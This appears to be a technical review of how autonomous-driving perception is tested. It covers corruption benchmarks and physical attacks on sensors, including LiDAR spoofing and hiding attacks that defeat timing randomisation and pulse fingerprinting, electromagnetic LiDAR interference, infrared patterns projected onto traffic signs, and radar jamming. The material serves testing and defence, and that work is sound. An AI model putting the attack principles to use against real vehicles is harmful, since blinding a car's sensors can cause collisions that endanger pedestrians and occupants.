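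Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so small and distant objects disappear first. A post five pixels wide, for example, keeps at most a third of its contrast when smeared sideways over fifteen pixels. LiDAR has a similar problem because a sweep takes time. At 20 sweeps a second, a car travelling at 72 km/h moves a metre during each sweep. Software corrects for this using an estimate of the car's motion, but an error in the estimate puts the points in the wrong place.

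Puddles and dark surfaces can leave a LiDAR without an echo. The effect of these missing points depends on how many the object had to begin with. In a sample of nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings, *DepthFusion* (Ji, Yang and Zhang, 2025) reports an average of 164 points on objects within 10 metres but fewer than one on objects at 30 to 50 metres. The harshest setting in *MultiCorrupt* deletes 90% of all points at random. A nearby car would still have about 16 left, but an object with five points has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of losing all of them, so the deletion mainly shortens the detector's range.

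Occlusion can hide how large an object is, as well as whether it is there. In three-dimensional benchmarks, the true box includes the hidden part of the object, so a box that perfectly fits the visible half of a car has an IoU of 0.5 and fails a threshold of 0.7. In a crowd, non-maximum suppression can delete the box of a pedestrian who stands mostly behind another, because the two boxes overlap so much. Dirt on the lens hides the same part of the image in every frame, so waiting for the next frame does not help.

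Misalignment affects detectors that combine sensors. To match a LiDAR point with the right pixel, the software needs the exact position and angle of the camera relative to the LiDAR. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which this angle drifted by 0.5 to 2 degrees in service because of heat, vibration and stress on the mountings. At 40 metres, a 2-degree error shifts points sideways by 1.4 metres, enough to match a pedestrian's LiDAR points with pixels from the wall alongside. Delays have the same effect on moving objects. If the image is a tenth of a second older than the LiDAR sweep, a car crossing at 15 metres per second is 1.5 metres out of place.

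### Results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C

Most of this work on driving builds on *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced 27 corruptions in five groups: weather, sensor faults, motion, changes to the objects themselves, and misalignment. Applying all 27 to the nuScenes dataset produced nuScenes-C. KITTI-C has 24 because the older KITTI dataset lacks the timing and position data that some corruptions need.

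The table gives mAP on nuScenes-C for four detectors, averaged over the five severities. RoboDistill is from Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. The other figures are from Dong and colleagues.

| Condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFusion (both) | RoboDistill (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.65 | 59.28 | 68.45 | 70.52 |
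| Snow | 5.73 | 55.90 | 62.84 | 69.00 |
| Fog | 32.76 | 43.78 | 54.10 | 68.00 |
| Fast-moving objects | 20.22 | 44.30 | 51.63 | 58.94 |
| LiDAR field of view cut | – | 20.84 | 27.17 | 47.34 |
| One sensor's data delayed | – | – | 49.02 | 59.87 |

BEVFormer retained only 14% of its score in simulated snow, while both detectors that used two kinds of sensor retained over 90%. RoboDistill retained 98% in snow and 96% in fog, and its training contributed a lot to those results, as explained below. RoboDistill retained only 67% when the LiDAR lost part of its field of view.

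Song and colleagues built on an earlier detector, Focals Conv, and raised its KITTI-C score in snow from 34.77 to 85.50, but its score with fast-moving objects rose only from 49.14 to 53.22.

The main KITTI-C figures cover cars only. PV-RCNN, a LiDAR detector, kept 94% of its clean score for cars in simulated fog, but its score for pedestrians fell from 54.49 to 0.67. Pedestrians are smaller than cars and return fewer points, so fog leaves fewer points to detect them with. Anyone who read only the car table would conclude that this detector works well in fog.

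The same fault can also have very different effects on the two benchmarks. Misaligning the camera and the LiDAR roughly halved the score of Focals Conv on KITTI-C, from 85.88 to 43.01, but lowered BEVFusion's score on nuScenes-C by less than 0.1 points. Different scoring rules may explain part of the gap. KITTI requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, whereas nuScenes accepts a box whose centre is close enough to the true centre. The detectors also combine their sensors differently. Yet Beemelmanns and colleagues, who rotated the sensors against each other by 1 to 3 degrees, describe BEVFusion as particularly sensitive to misalignment. Testers therefore need to measure the effect of misalignment on the detector they are evaluating.

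### The effect on a complete task

A detection score doesn't measure whether the damage would have changed what a machine did. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this for robot arms. It tests control policies rather than detectors. These are models that turn camera images, a written instruction and the arm's position into movements. Each of seven policies attempted 40 simulated household tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, under 22 kinds of disturbance at three severities. Ten of the 22 affect the robot's view. The rest garble the instruction, falsify the arm's position data, interfere with its movements or change the scene.

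The policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs. Averaged over all disturbances, success fell to between 40% and 63%. Occlusion reduced success the most. When random shapes covered 10%, 20% or 40% of the image, the policies retained on average 32.7% of their undisturbed success rate, compared with 78% when the researchers put irrelevant objects in the scene.

Two of the policies changed places. AVA-VLA succeeded in 95.00% of clean runs and 49.67% of disturbed ones, and CogACT in 94.00% and 58.33%. Their retained performance is

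$$\text{AVA-VLA: } \frac{49.67}{95.00} \approx 52.3\%, \qquad \text{CogACT: } \frac{58.33}{94.00} \approx 62.1\%.$$

AVA-VLA's lead in the clean test is too small to separate the two policies, since each had only 200 clean runs and one percentage point is two runs. The disturbed test does separate them, with a gap of almost nine points over 13,200 runs per policy, although these runs reuse the same 40 tasks and are therefore not independent.

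### When a sensor fails

Whether a car with cameras and LiDAR can keep detecting objects when one of them fails depends on how its detector combines their data. TransFusion, for example, picks candidate objects from the LiDAR data alone, then uses the camera images to refine them. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that any disturbance of the LiDAR data causes an exceptionally large drop in TransFusion's performance.

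The tests by Dong and colleagues show the same imbalance. Image noise lowered TransFusion's mAP by only 2.5%, while errors in correcting the LiDAR data for the car's own motion lowered it from 66.38 to 9.01. FUTR3D, a detector that relies more on its cameras, lost 12.9% of its mAP to image noise but still scored 31.87 with the faulty motion correction.

Training can create the same dependence in a detector whose design treats both sensors equally. If the LiDAR works in every training example, the detector can reach a low error by taking nearly all its position information from the LiDAR.

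In RoboDistill, Song and colleagues also compared the full detector with camera-only and LiDAR-only versions. When they cut the LiDAR's field of view, the LiDAR-only version scored 47.33 and the full detector 47.34, so the six working cameras contributed almost nothing. The camera-only version, which this fault does not affect, scored 53.27, so the full detector would have done better without its LiDAR. Comparing a fused detector with its single-sensor versions is useful in any test of sensor loss, because a score of 47 can look respectable to a reader who doesn't know that the cameras alone reached 53.

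One remedy is to remove sensors at random during training. For each example, the training software keeps both sensors, blanks the camera or blanks the LiDAR, and asks for the same correct boxes in every case. In symbols, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[L\big(f(m_C x_C,\; m_L x_L),\, y\big)\Big],$$

where $x_C$ and $x_L$ are the camera and LiDAR data, $y$ is the correct set of boxes, $L$ is the error, and the switches $(m_C, m_L)$ are drawn at random from $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. A detector that ignores its cameras now makes large errors whenever the LiDAR is blank. Narayanan and colleagues use random sensor removal too, and add a component that estimates, for each location around the car, how far to trust each sensor.

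The detector CMT, which had this kind of training, performed best in *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark applies 16 faults to nuScenes. Five affect one kind of sensor, five affect both (such as fog and misalignment), and six pair a camera fault with a LiDAR fault. Most single failures, including dead cameras and incomplete LiDAR echoes, had little effect on the six detectors tested, but removing some of the LiDAR's beams did a lot of damage even with the cameras intact. Performance also fell sharply when dead cameras and incomplete echoes occurred together.

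A small drop in score when cameras fail is only partly reassuring. At the highest severity, the benchmark removes five of the six camera views. A detector whose score barely drops under these conditions was probably getting little from its cameras, and would have little to fall back on if the LiDAR failed. Testing each fault separately would not reveal this weakness.

The detector with the best clean score in *MSC-Bench* was not the most robust. IS-Fusion had the highest nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with the accuracy of each box's position, size and direction. It scored 74.00 on clean data and retained an average of 62.10% of that under faults. CMT scored 72.90 and retained 67.17%. These figures imply average scores under faults of about 46.0 for IS-Fusion and 49.0 for CMT, so CMT also did better in absolute terms. Random sensor removal during training may not fully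 explain CMT's robustness, because CMT also used a different image backbone and larger images than the other five detectors.

Liu and colleagues concluded that robustness does not closely follow clean performance, whereas Dong and colleagues found that it largely does. The two findings are compatible. Dong and colleagues compared detectors with clean scores from 7 to 86 on KITTI, a range so wide that the better detector will usually stay ahead under corruption too. The six detectors in *MSC-Bench* all had clean scores between 69 and 74, close enough that differences in robustness could easily change their order. Someone choosing among the leading detectors is also comparing close clean scores.

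Retained performance also depends on which score a benchmark uses. When the LiDAR's field of view was cut, CenterPoint retained 35% of its mAP but 70% of its NDS. NDS gives credit for how well the boxes fit the detected objects, and that fit can stay about the same even when half the objects are missed. *MSC-Bench* calculates its retained percentages from NDS, so the share of objects that the detectors still found may have been lower.

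### Synthetic and real weather

All of these results depend on how closely the software imitates real damage. Dong and colleagues simulated rain, snow and fog in LiDAR data using the physics of scattering, and in images using filters that add streaks, flakes and haze. They report that detectors perform consistently in synthetic and real weather, and the LiDAR figures support this. CenterPoint scored 56.08 in synthetic rain and 54.20 on the rainy recordings already in nuScenes.

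The synthetic and real figures are much further apart for cameras. BEVFormer scored 24.97 in synthetic rain and 43.95 in real rain, slightly above its 41.02 in sunshine. The filter made rain look like a severe problem, although the detector's score did not fall in the real recordings. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this gap but point out that the detectors still rank in much the same order. This fits Hardt's observation that image classifiers' rankings carry over to new data better than their scores do.

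Real recordings make it hard to isolate the effect of a single condition. CenterPoint's score fell from 56.69 by day to 30.98 at night, although LiDAR does not need daylight. Something other than darkness must differ between the two sets of recordings, perhaps the streets or the mix of objects. Similarly, a tester can rarely record the same traffic in both rain and dry weather, so the effect of the rain gets mixed up with everything else that differed that day. Still, a modest set of real recordings from the intended area of use can show whether the simulation exaggerates these effects.

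Some evidence suggests that improvements on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural conditions. Michaelis and colleagues repainted their training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which discourages a detector from relying on fine texture. This improved performance on the synthetic corruptions, and they found that such gains were associated with better performance in conditions such as rain and snow. One of their tests of "natural" conditions, Foggy Cityscapes, used carefully simulated fog, so it is weaker evidence than the tests on real driving footage.

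Simulated weather also has to be consistent between sensors. If a benchmark adds thick fog to the images but thin fog to the LiDAR data, a fused detector can succeed by relying on LiDAR data that real thick fog would have degraded more. Beemelmanns and colleagues avoid this by deriving the fog in the images from the settings of the LiDAR simulation.

### Training on the tested corruptions

A corruption benchmark is meant to show how well a detector works in conditions it was not trained on. Michaelis and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on any of the fifteen test corruptions, and provide four others for use during development. A network trained on a particular filter can learn to undo it without getting any better at handling other kinds of damage.

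RoboDistill did not follow this rule. Before training the detector, Song and colleagues trained its image component to restore driving images that they had damaged with all the corruption types in the benchmark. The detector scored 86.81 in rain on KITTI-C with this step and 56.76 without it. The step also adapted a general-purpose image model to road scenes, which may account for some of the gain. By comparison, Dong and colleagues tried several generic ways of varying the training data and found that they hardly helped.

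Manufacturers should train a car's detector on simulated rain, but the resulting score is evidence of how the detector performs in the kind of rain the simulator produces. It is much weaker evidence of how the detector would perform in sleet or with a cracked lens.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, handled this better by reserving some corruptions for testing. RESBev is an add-on that predicts the current frame's content from the previous frame and uses the prediction to repair the detector's internal picture of the scene. The researchers trained it on fog, excessive brightness, lost frames and two computed attacks. They then tested it on those five disturbances and on five new ones: snow, darkness, dead cameras, noise and a third attack. Attached to BEVFormer, it raised the average NDS from 33.8 to 51.1 on the disturbances from training and from 27.9 to 50.8 on the new ones,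 both close to the clean score of 53.3.

However, the new disturbances partly overlap with those used in training. Darkness and excessive brightness both rescale pixel values, and a dead camera resembles a lost frame. A harder test would exclude a whole family of disturbances from training, for example by training without any weather effects and then testing on fog and snow.

With RESBev attached, SimpleBEV, a model that maps the vehicles around the car, scored between 33.71 and 33.79 under all seven non-adversarial disturbances, compared with 55.91 on clean data. Scores this uniform suggest that the output depends mostly on the prediction and very little on the damaged image. But RESBev's results with another model stayed almost level over 50 damaged frames in a row, which would be hard to achieve by prediction alone. Replacing the current images with blank ones would show how much they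 contribute.

### Averages over arbitrary severities

"Severity 3" has no fixed meaning. Song and colleagues note that the levels in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C are not calibrated directly to physical quantities such as visibility. Zhuo and colleagues chose their levels to avoid excessive drops in performance, which is reasonable for comparing methods but means the average cannot show how far performance can fall. *MultiCorrupt* and *MSC-Bench* are easier to interpret because both give visibility in metres and snowfall in millimetres per hour.

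Even when severity is measured in physical units, an average score can hide a sudden failure. Liu and colleagues found that detector performance held steady in the first two levels of fog, with visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, but dropped dramatically at 50 metres. This fits the calculation above, in which a LiDAR echo from 30 metres away keeps 30% of its strength when visibility is 150 metres and 3% when it is 50 metres. If the benchmark had stopped at 100 metres, the same detectors might have looked almost unaffected by fog.

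*LIBERO-MOR* reports that the policy OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% of its clean success rate at three increasing levels of motion blur. The average, about 30%, does not describe its performance at either extreme. Leaving out the strongest blur would raise the average to about 45% without any change to the policy. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68% at all three levels.

The choice of corruptions affects the average in the same way. Focals Conv retained 84% of its score across KITTI-C but only 40% in snow. Many of the other corruptions are mild forms of sensor noise that barely affect it, and adding more of them would raise the average further. A tester can weight the conditions by how often they occur in the intended use, and plot the score against visibility or the share of points lost. The plot shows where performance drops below the required level, and that limit can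 go into the system's operational design domain.

### Random damage and deliberate attack

A high score on any of these benchmarks is weak evidence of resistance to an opponent, because random damage and computed damage add up differently. Suppose a detector's confidence that it sees a pedestrian were a simple weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, all with weights of size $a$. Random changes of size $\varepsilon$ push the sum up at some pixels and down at others, so most of them cancel and the typical change is $\varepsilon a\sqrt{n}$. An opponent who knows the weights can make every change push downwards, for a total of $\varepsilon a n$. The ratio is

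$$\frac{\varepsilon a n}{\varepsilon a \sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n},$$

or 1,000 for an image with a million pixel values. Real detectors are not simple sums, so the figure is only an illustration, but the effect is real. It is why the attack by Jayasundara and colleagues brought DINO close to zero while random noise of the same size did almost nothing.

In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, BEVFormer's NDS without RESBev fell from 51.8 to 30.0 under random noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 30% of the image's brightness range. One of the computed attacks lowered it to 28.2 by changing pixels by at most 0.4% to 1.6% of the full range. The noise had to be about twenty times larger to do similar damage. A detector could therefore pass a noise test by a wide margin and still fail against changes too small for a person to notice.

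The two kinds of test overlap when an opponent can cause a condition on the list. Covering a camera removes the same data as a broken cable, and dazzling a sensor with a laser can also leave it with little usable data. An altered road sign may be even harder to read correctly in glare. Corruption results give a minimum for the damage such an opponent could do, because the opponent can also choose the moment and combine faults.

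The average is the wrong figure to use when an opponent can choose the corruption. BEVFusion scored 61.03 over all the corruptions in nuScenes-C, but an opponent who could block part of the LiDAR's view could lower that to 27.17. The lower score is itself an average over five severities, with the LiDAR's coverage ranging from 210 degrees down to 90.

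## Testing deliberate interference with sensor signals

An opponent can blind part of a LiDAR's view without touching the vehicle. Light or radio energy sent from outside can enter a sensor along with the genuine signal, and the sensor turns both into measurements, so the point cloud or image already contains false data when it reaches the detector. Interference is called spoofing when the sensor records false signals as real measurements, and jamming when it mainly drowns out the real signals. To imitate either by editing recordings, a tester first needs to know what the sensor would have output, and only measurements on real hardware can show that.

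### How false pulses add and remove points

After each laser shot, a LiDAR records the incoming light for a short time, finds a peak and calculates the distance from its delay. A pulse from another source can therefore produce a point where there is no object. It can shift a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways, because the LiDAR determines direction from where the beam was pointing.

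LiDARs commonly report only the strongest return from each shot. A false pulse stronger than the genuine echo replaces it, so one pulse can remove a real point and add a false one elsewhere. In an appearing attack, each pulse must be timed so that the false points form a plausible surface. A hiding attack only has to move an object's points away from it, whether to random distances or so close to the sensor that its software discards them as unreliable.

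To place false points precisely, an attacker must predict when the LiDAR will fire. An error of 10 nanoseconds misplaces a point by 1.5 metres. Newer LiDARs make this prediction difficult by varying the interval between shots, a feature called timing randomisation. It protects well against carefully timed pulses but less well against a dense stream of pulses, because some will arrive whenever the LiDAR is detecting returns.

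Pulse fingerprinting helps a LiDAR reject a stream of attack pulses. The LiDAR sends two pulses with a varying gap between them and accepts only returns with the same gap. A dense stream can still contain a matching pair by chance. More pulses would make a chance match less likely, but eye-safety rules limit the total laser power. With $N$ pulses per measurement, each gets $1/N$ of the power, and the range shrinks by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four pulses would roughly halve the range. Manufacturers introduced both features to keep LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, not to stop an attacker.

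### Nine LiDARs compared

Until 2023, researchers studied attacks on LiDAR detectors almost entirely with one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model with neither feature. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) tested nine LiDARs, six of them from a newer generation. The table gives the main measurements for seven of the nine. The last column is the share of real points that a dense, untimed stream of pulses removed from the affected part of the view.

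| LiDAR | Protective feature | False points added | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 78% |
| VLP-32c | none | 9,711 | 72% |
| Horizon | timing randomisation | 19,182 | 80% |
| Helios | timing randomisation | 3,203 | 25% |
| L515 | timing randomisation | 321 | 91% |
| OS1-32 | timing randomisation | 28 | 44% |
| XT32 | pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 2% |

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker could place about 200 false points in a chosen pattern, although nobody had properly demonstrated this. They underestimated the danger for the VLP-16, on which Sato and colleagues placed over 6,000, in the shape of a car, a person and even text. A real car close ahead returns about 2,000 points, so an attacker could imitate the whole car without finding a weakness in the detector.

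It had also overestimated how widely the attack would work. The researchers could choose the pattern of false points on only one of the seven sensors, the VLP-16. The VLP-32c is almost as old, but it fires two lasers at once, so false points appear in pairs at the same distance. On the five newer sensors, timing randomisation or fingerprinting made it practically impossible to place false points precisely.

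Hiding attacks carried over much better because they do not need precise placement. Helios's 25% is lower mainly because the sensor has an unusually tall field of view. In the central part of that field, where other vehicles appear, its removal rate was similar to the other sensors'.

The test shows little about how well the OS1-32 resists laser interference, because the researchers had no laser that matched the sensor's uncommon wavelength. The interference added or removed only 28 points, but an attacker with a matching laser might do far more damage.

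### The detector changes the result

To test how these point clouds would affect a detector, Sato and colleagues added the measured effects to recorded scenes. They represented fingerprinting by keeping only 100 randomly chosen points of a phantom car. This reduced the success of appearing attacks by 3% on average, compared with 63% for hiding attacks. Many detectors will report a car from a handful of points, so it is hard to hide a real car from them but easy to fool them with a sparse phantom.

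This trade-off depended heavily on the training data. One test used phantom cars scattered by timing randomisation against five versions of the detector PointPillars, each trained on a different dataset. The attack succeeded on average 100% of the time against the version trained on nuScenes, 90% for Lyft, 30% for KITTI, 16% for Waymo and 10% for the version used in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A carmaker that retrains its detector on new data therefore can't rely on LiDAR tests it ran with the old version.

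The researchers also simulated a car running Apollo at 40 km/h towards a stationary sedan. When the hiding attack began at least 18 metres from the sedan, the car hit it in all ten runs with each of the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and Helios. When the attack began at 10 metres, the car hit the sedan in one run out of thirty. With the XT32 there were no collisions at any starting distance, although the attack still hid the vehicle from some detectors up to 32% of the time. Sato and colleagues suggest that the tracking software, which follows objects from frame to frame, kept track of the vehicle when the detectors missed it.

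### What a simulation takes from the hardware

The simulated results are reliable only if the assumptions about the sensor are accurate. On the VLP-16, Sato and colleagues found that false points missed their intended distance by about 10 centimetres within a frame, and that the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames. An earlier study had guessed that these errors were much larger. Applying those guesses to the same detectors generally lowered the attack's simulated success rate, making the attack look weaker than it was.

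Their model of timing randomisation may also contain an error. They give the formula $c\,\Delta t/2$ for converting a timing difference $\Delta t$ into a distance, but the distances in their results match $c\,\Delta t$. For the L515, they report a timing spread of 25 nanoseconds, which is 3.75 metres by the formula, but they list 7.5 metres. The distances for the other four sensors with this feature are also doubled. If this is a mistake, the simulations scattered the phantom's points twice as widely as the real sensors would have, and the success rates need recalculating. The direct counts of points added and removed are unaffected.

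It isn't clear whether the success rates would rise or fall. Sato and colleagues recommend as much randomisation as possible, yet the KITTI version of PointPillars reported the phantom 2% of the time with the narrowest scatter and 60% with the widest. A loose scoring rule may be partly responsible, since it counted any overlap between a reported box and the phantom's intended position as a success. *ATLAS* and other simulated benchmarks also depend on choices like these, so a tester using one should trace each simulated effect back to a measurement on a named sensor.

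The sensor's generation also matters outside object detection. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack that distorts a vehicle's estimate of its own position by injecting points in shapes that depend on a known scan pattern. According to the paper, newer LiDARs with timing randomisation or pulse signatures may limit the attack.

### A car at 60 km/h

The hardware measurements so far all used a stationary LiDAR. Earlier demonstrations on moving targets had reached at most 5 km/h, so it was unclear whether interference could stay on a sensor on a fast car. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from as far away as 110 metres.

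They also found a way to bypass the fingerprinting that had protected the XT32. A new version of the attack, which used partial knowledge of the sensor's scan timing, removed 96% of the points within a 20-degree sector, compared with about 20% at best for the old version. In a stationary outdoor test, it prevented Apollo's detector from detecting a car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The XT32's clean record in the driving simulation therefore applied only to the older attack. With a 60-degree sector, the new attack removed only 38% of the points.

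For the high-speed test, a person drove the car along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds. The table shows their results at 60 km/h for two newer sensors, the Horizon with timing randomisation and the AT128 with fingerprinting. It also shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian without any attack.

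| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, missed without attack | Horizon, attack success | AT128, missed without attack | AT128, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

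In the Horizon results, the detector always found the pedestrian at 20 to 40 metres without the attack and almost never did with it. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop once it brakes, and half a second of delay adds another eight. If the attack hides a pedestrian until the car is 20 metres away, the car may be unable to avoid them.

Against the AT128, the attack's success rate fell to 50% at 20 to 30 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute this to scans in which their equipment failed to register the LiDAR's laser. But the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of cases at that distance with no attack. If "success" means that the detector missed the pedestrian, as it appears to, the attack had no measurable effect there. The evidence that the attack works on this sensor is convincing only at longer distances.

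The percentages also rest on little data. At ten frames a second, a car at 60 km/h crosses each ten-metre band in six frames, so four runs give about 24 frames per band. Success rates at the lower speeds were broadly similar, which is some evidence that the Horizon result was not due to chance.

### The test with Autoware

Sato and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a small autonomous vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Unlike the high-speed test, in which no driving software controlled the car, this was a closed-loop test, meaning that the sensor data determined what the vehicle did next. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car when there was no interference, but drove into it under the hiding attack. In a second trial, the researchers created a phantom wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there for as long as the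 attack lasted.

This is direct evidence that interference can cause a collision, though under much easier conditions than in the high-speed test. The vehicle drove at 5 km/h in the hiding trial and 15 km/h in the phantom trial. Its LiDAR was the older VLP-32c, which has neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting, and its software found objects by grouping neighbouring points instead of using a trained detector. The study does not show that an autonomous car with a newer LiDAR would crash at 60 km/h. Sato and colleagues consider it very likely, and the two experiments together make it plausible.

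Both experiments also took place on a straight, flat road with the LiDAR at a known, fixed height. On a hilly or winding road, the sensor would move up and down relative to the attacker, whose equipment could track it only horizontally. Sato and colleagues argue that cars usually reach high speeds on straight, flat roads, and that tracking a sensor vertically would not be hard. They may be right, but the reported success rates do not cover vertical tracking or a car whose cameras could have seen the pedestrian.

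Before publication, Sato and colleagues informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies that develop automated driving of their findings. Robotaxi operators may have protections that outsiders cannot test, and some use LiDARs that are not commercially available. A result from a commercial sensor is therefore a reason to test a robotaxi, but it can't be used to estimate how the robotaxi would perform.

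### Better fingerprints and recovered echoes

The weakness of a fingerprint based only on timing is that a dense stream offers many chances of a match. Suppose that a random pair of false pulses has a one-in-five chance of matching the gap, and that 20 such pairs arrive while the LiDAR is listening. If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one match is

$$1-(1-0.2)^{20} \approx 99\%.$$

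Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, propose varying the relative strength of the two pulses as well. Both pulses travel the same path and reflect off the same surface, so they weaken by the same factor and their ratio survives. If one false pair in ten also had the right ratio, the chance of a match per pair would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the chance over 20 pairs from 99% to 33%. (These probabilities are invented to show the principle.)

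In a test with a pedestrian at 40 metres, a prototype retained 73% of its measurements under attack, compared with none without the new check. However, Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than running the complete system. They worked indoors and used the 2023 attack, not the later one that defeats timing-based fingerprints. They also note that the method would need extra protection against an attacker who sends the LiDAR's own pulses back to it.

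Another approach is to recover the real echo after the interference has arrived. LiDARs usually discard the full record of incoming light once they have picked a peak, but that record often still contains the real echo. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that many LiDARs receive light from several directions at once. A jamming beam is wide enough to reach all the receivers, so it leaves the same pattern in each, while real echoes vary with the objects that reflect them. A neural network learns to identify the shared pattern and removes it before the LiDAR picks a peak.

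Because recording real attacks in many places is impractical, Yoshida and colleagues trained the network entirely on simulated interference, which they built from ordinary driving data and the sensors' specifications. When they tested it on a production-ready LiDAR, the network recovered 92% of hidden vehicles with the sensor stationary and 73% while driving. This drop shows why a defence trained in simulation also needs testing on real hardware in motion. The method also requires the full record of the light the sensor receives, which most LiDARs do not output.

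### Electromagnetic interference with LiDAR

Randomised timing and fingerprints protect the optical path, but a LiDAR's wires and circuits can still pick up radio energy. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, exposed five commercial LiDARs to electromagnetic interference, which added noise to the measured distances, removed points, created false ones and, on some models, switched the LiDAR off.

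Some of these effects came from the LiDAR's own safety functions. A LiDAR monitors its temperature, power supply and scanning mechanism, and may discard data or shut down if a reading indicates a fault. An attacker can trigger the same response by causing false readings. This attack doesn't need a fake echo, so an optical fingerprint would not block it.

All five models lost points, but only the VLP-16 and the RS-16 lost every point. Four showed distance noise. Only two shut down, the VLP-16 at a distance of 30 centimetres and the RS-M1 at 50, and both needed a restart. Jin and colleagues suggest that newer models handle serious faults better. It helps to log the LiDAR's fault messages along with its point cloud, because a car can respond more easily to a reported failure than to data that falsely shows an empty road.

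Distance noise was fairly harmless. The researchers added errors of up to 10 centimetres, a level they had measured on hardware, to the KITTI recordings. All five detectors they tested kept more than 92% of their average precision, a smaller loss than the distorted point clouds might suggest.

Removing points was much more damaging. With the VLP-16 on a car moving at less than 10 km/h, the attack hid another vehicle in 436 of 500 frames (87.2%) when the attacker followed the car, and in 167 of 200 (83.5%) when the attacker stood at the roadside. Each figure comes from only five runs. The attacker also had to be within about four metres, and the longest successful range in a stationary test was 5.5 metres. Jin and colleagues did not test a commercial autonomous vehicle.

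### Infrared light and cameras

A camera's image sensor responds to near-infrared light that people cannot see. Many cameras have a filter that blocks this light, but some carmakers leave the filter out because it reduces performance in the dark. For *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs and photographed them with cameras without the filter. The signs looked normal to a person, but software misread them or failed to detect them.

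The researchers tested five effects, including making a stop sign look like a speed limit and making a sign disappear, with ten patterns for each. All the patterns worked indoors. Outdoors, the success rate was 80% to 100%. From a moving car, the patterns worked in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames at 10 km/h and 84.4% to 98% at 30 km/h. As a control, the researchers lit the signs with plain infrared light and no pattern. The software still read the signs correctly, so the errors came from the pattern, not just the extra light.

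The attack becomes less effective in brighter light. The stationary tests took place at about 1,000 lux, roughly the level of an overcast day, whereas full daylight exceeds 10,000. In simulations on German signs, the attack made the software read a speed limit as the lowest one 96% of the time in near-darkness, 41% at 4,000 lux and only 5% at 5,000 lux. Attacks that hid a sign were less sensitive to brightness and still worked 56% or 85% of the time at 5,000 lux, depending on the detector. Testers who use only one light level could therefore miss this decline or, in bright sun, the attack itself.

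Zimmer and colleagues used openly available datasets and models, not the software in any production car. They also tried a defence that counts the separate shapes in an image of a sign, since the projected pattern adds many. This cut the attack's success to about 2% in stationary images, but only to 25% from a moving car, where distant signs were small and hard to analyse. An infrared filter would stop the light before it reached the image sensor, but would worsen night vision. Any such test should therefore first establish whether the camera has this filter.

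### Jamming and spoofing radar

Many car radars send a signal whose frequency rises steadily and compare it with the returning echo. If the frequency rises at a rate $S$, an echo from distance $d$ comes back after a delay of $2d/c$ and differs from the outgoing signal by

$$\Delta f = \frac{2dS}{c}.$$

The radar calculates distance from the frequency difference between the sweep it transmits and the echo it receives. An outside signal that copies the sweep with the wrong delay can therefore appear as an object at a false distance. A signal that does not match the sweep tends to raise the background noise instead, which hides weak echoes first, such as those from pedestrians.

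Jamming also has an advantage in signal strength, because it makes a one-way trip. In open space, its power falls with the square of the distance, while a radar echo from a small object falls with the fourth power. If the jammer stands next to the object, the ratio of echo to interference is proportional to

$$\frac{1/d^4}{1/d^2} = \frac{1}{d^2}.$$

Halving the distance makes the echo four times stronger relative to the interference, so a pedestrian hidden at 60 metres may become detectable at 30. A useful test has to cover the whole approach and find the distance at which the radar can detect the pedestrian. Testers can then compare that distance with the car's stopping distance.

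Sato and colleagues suggest combining LiDAR with cameras and radar as a possible safeguard, but they cite demonstrations from 2016 and 2019 that radar is vulnerable too. Their measurements cover only LiDAR, and the success rates cannot be applied to radar, which uses different signals and processing. A tester who relies on radar as the backup has to test the radar model installed in the car, with its own filtering switched on, on the same approaches with and without interference.

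## How overall accuracy can hide a successful attack

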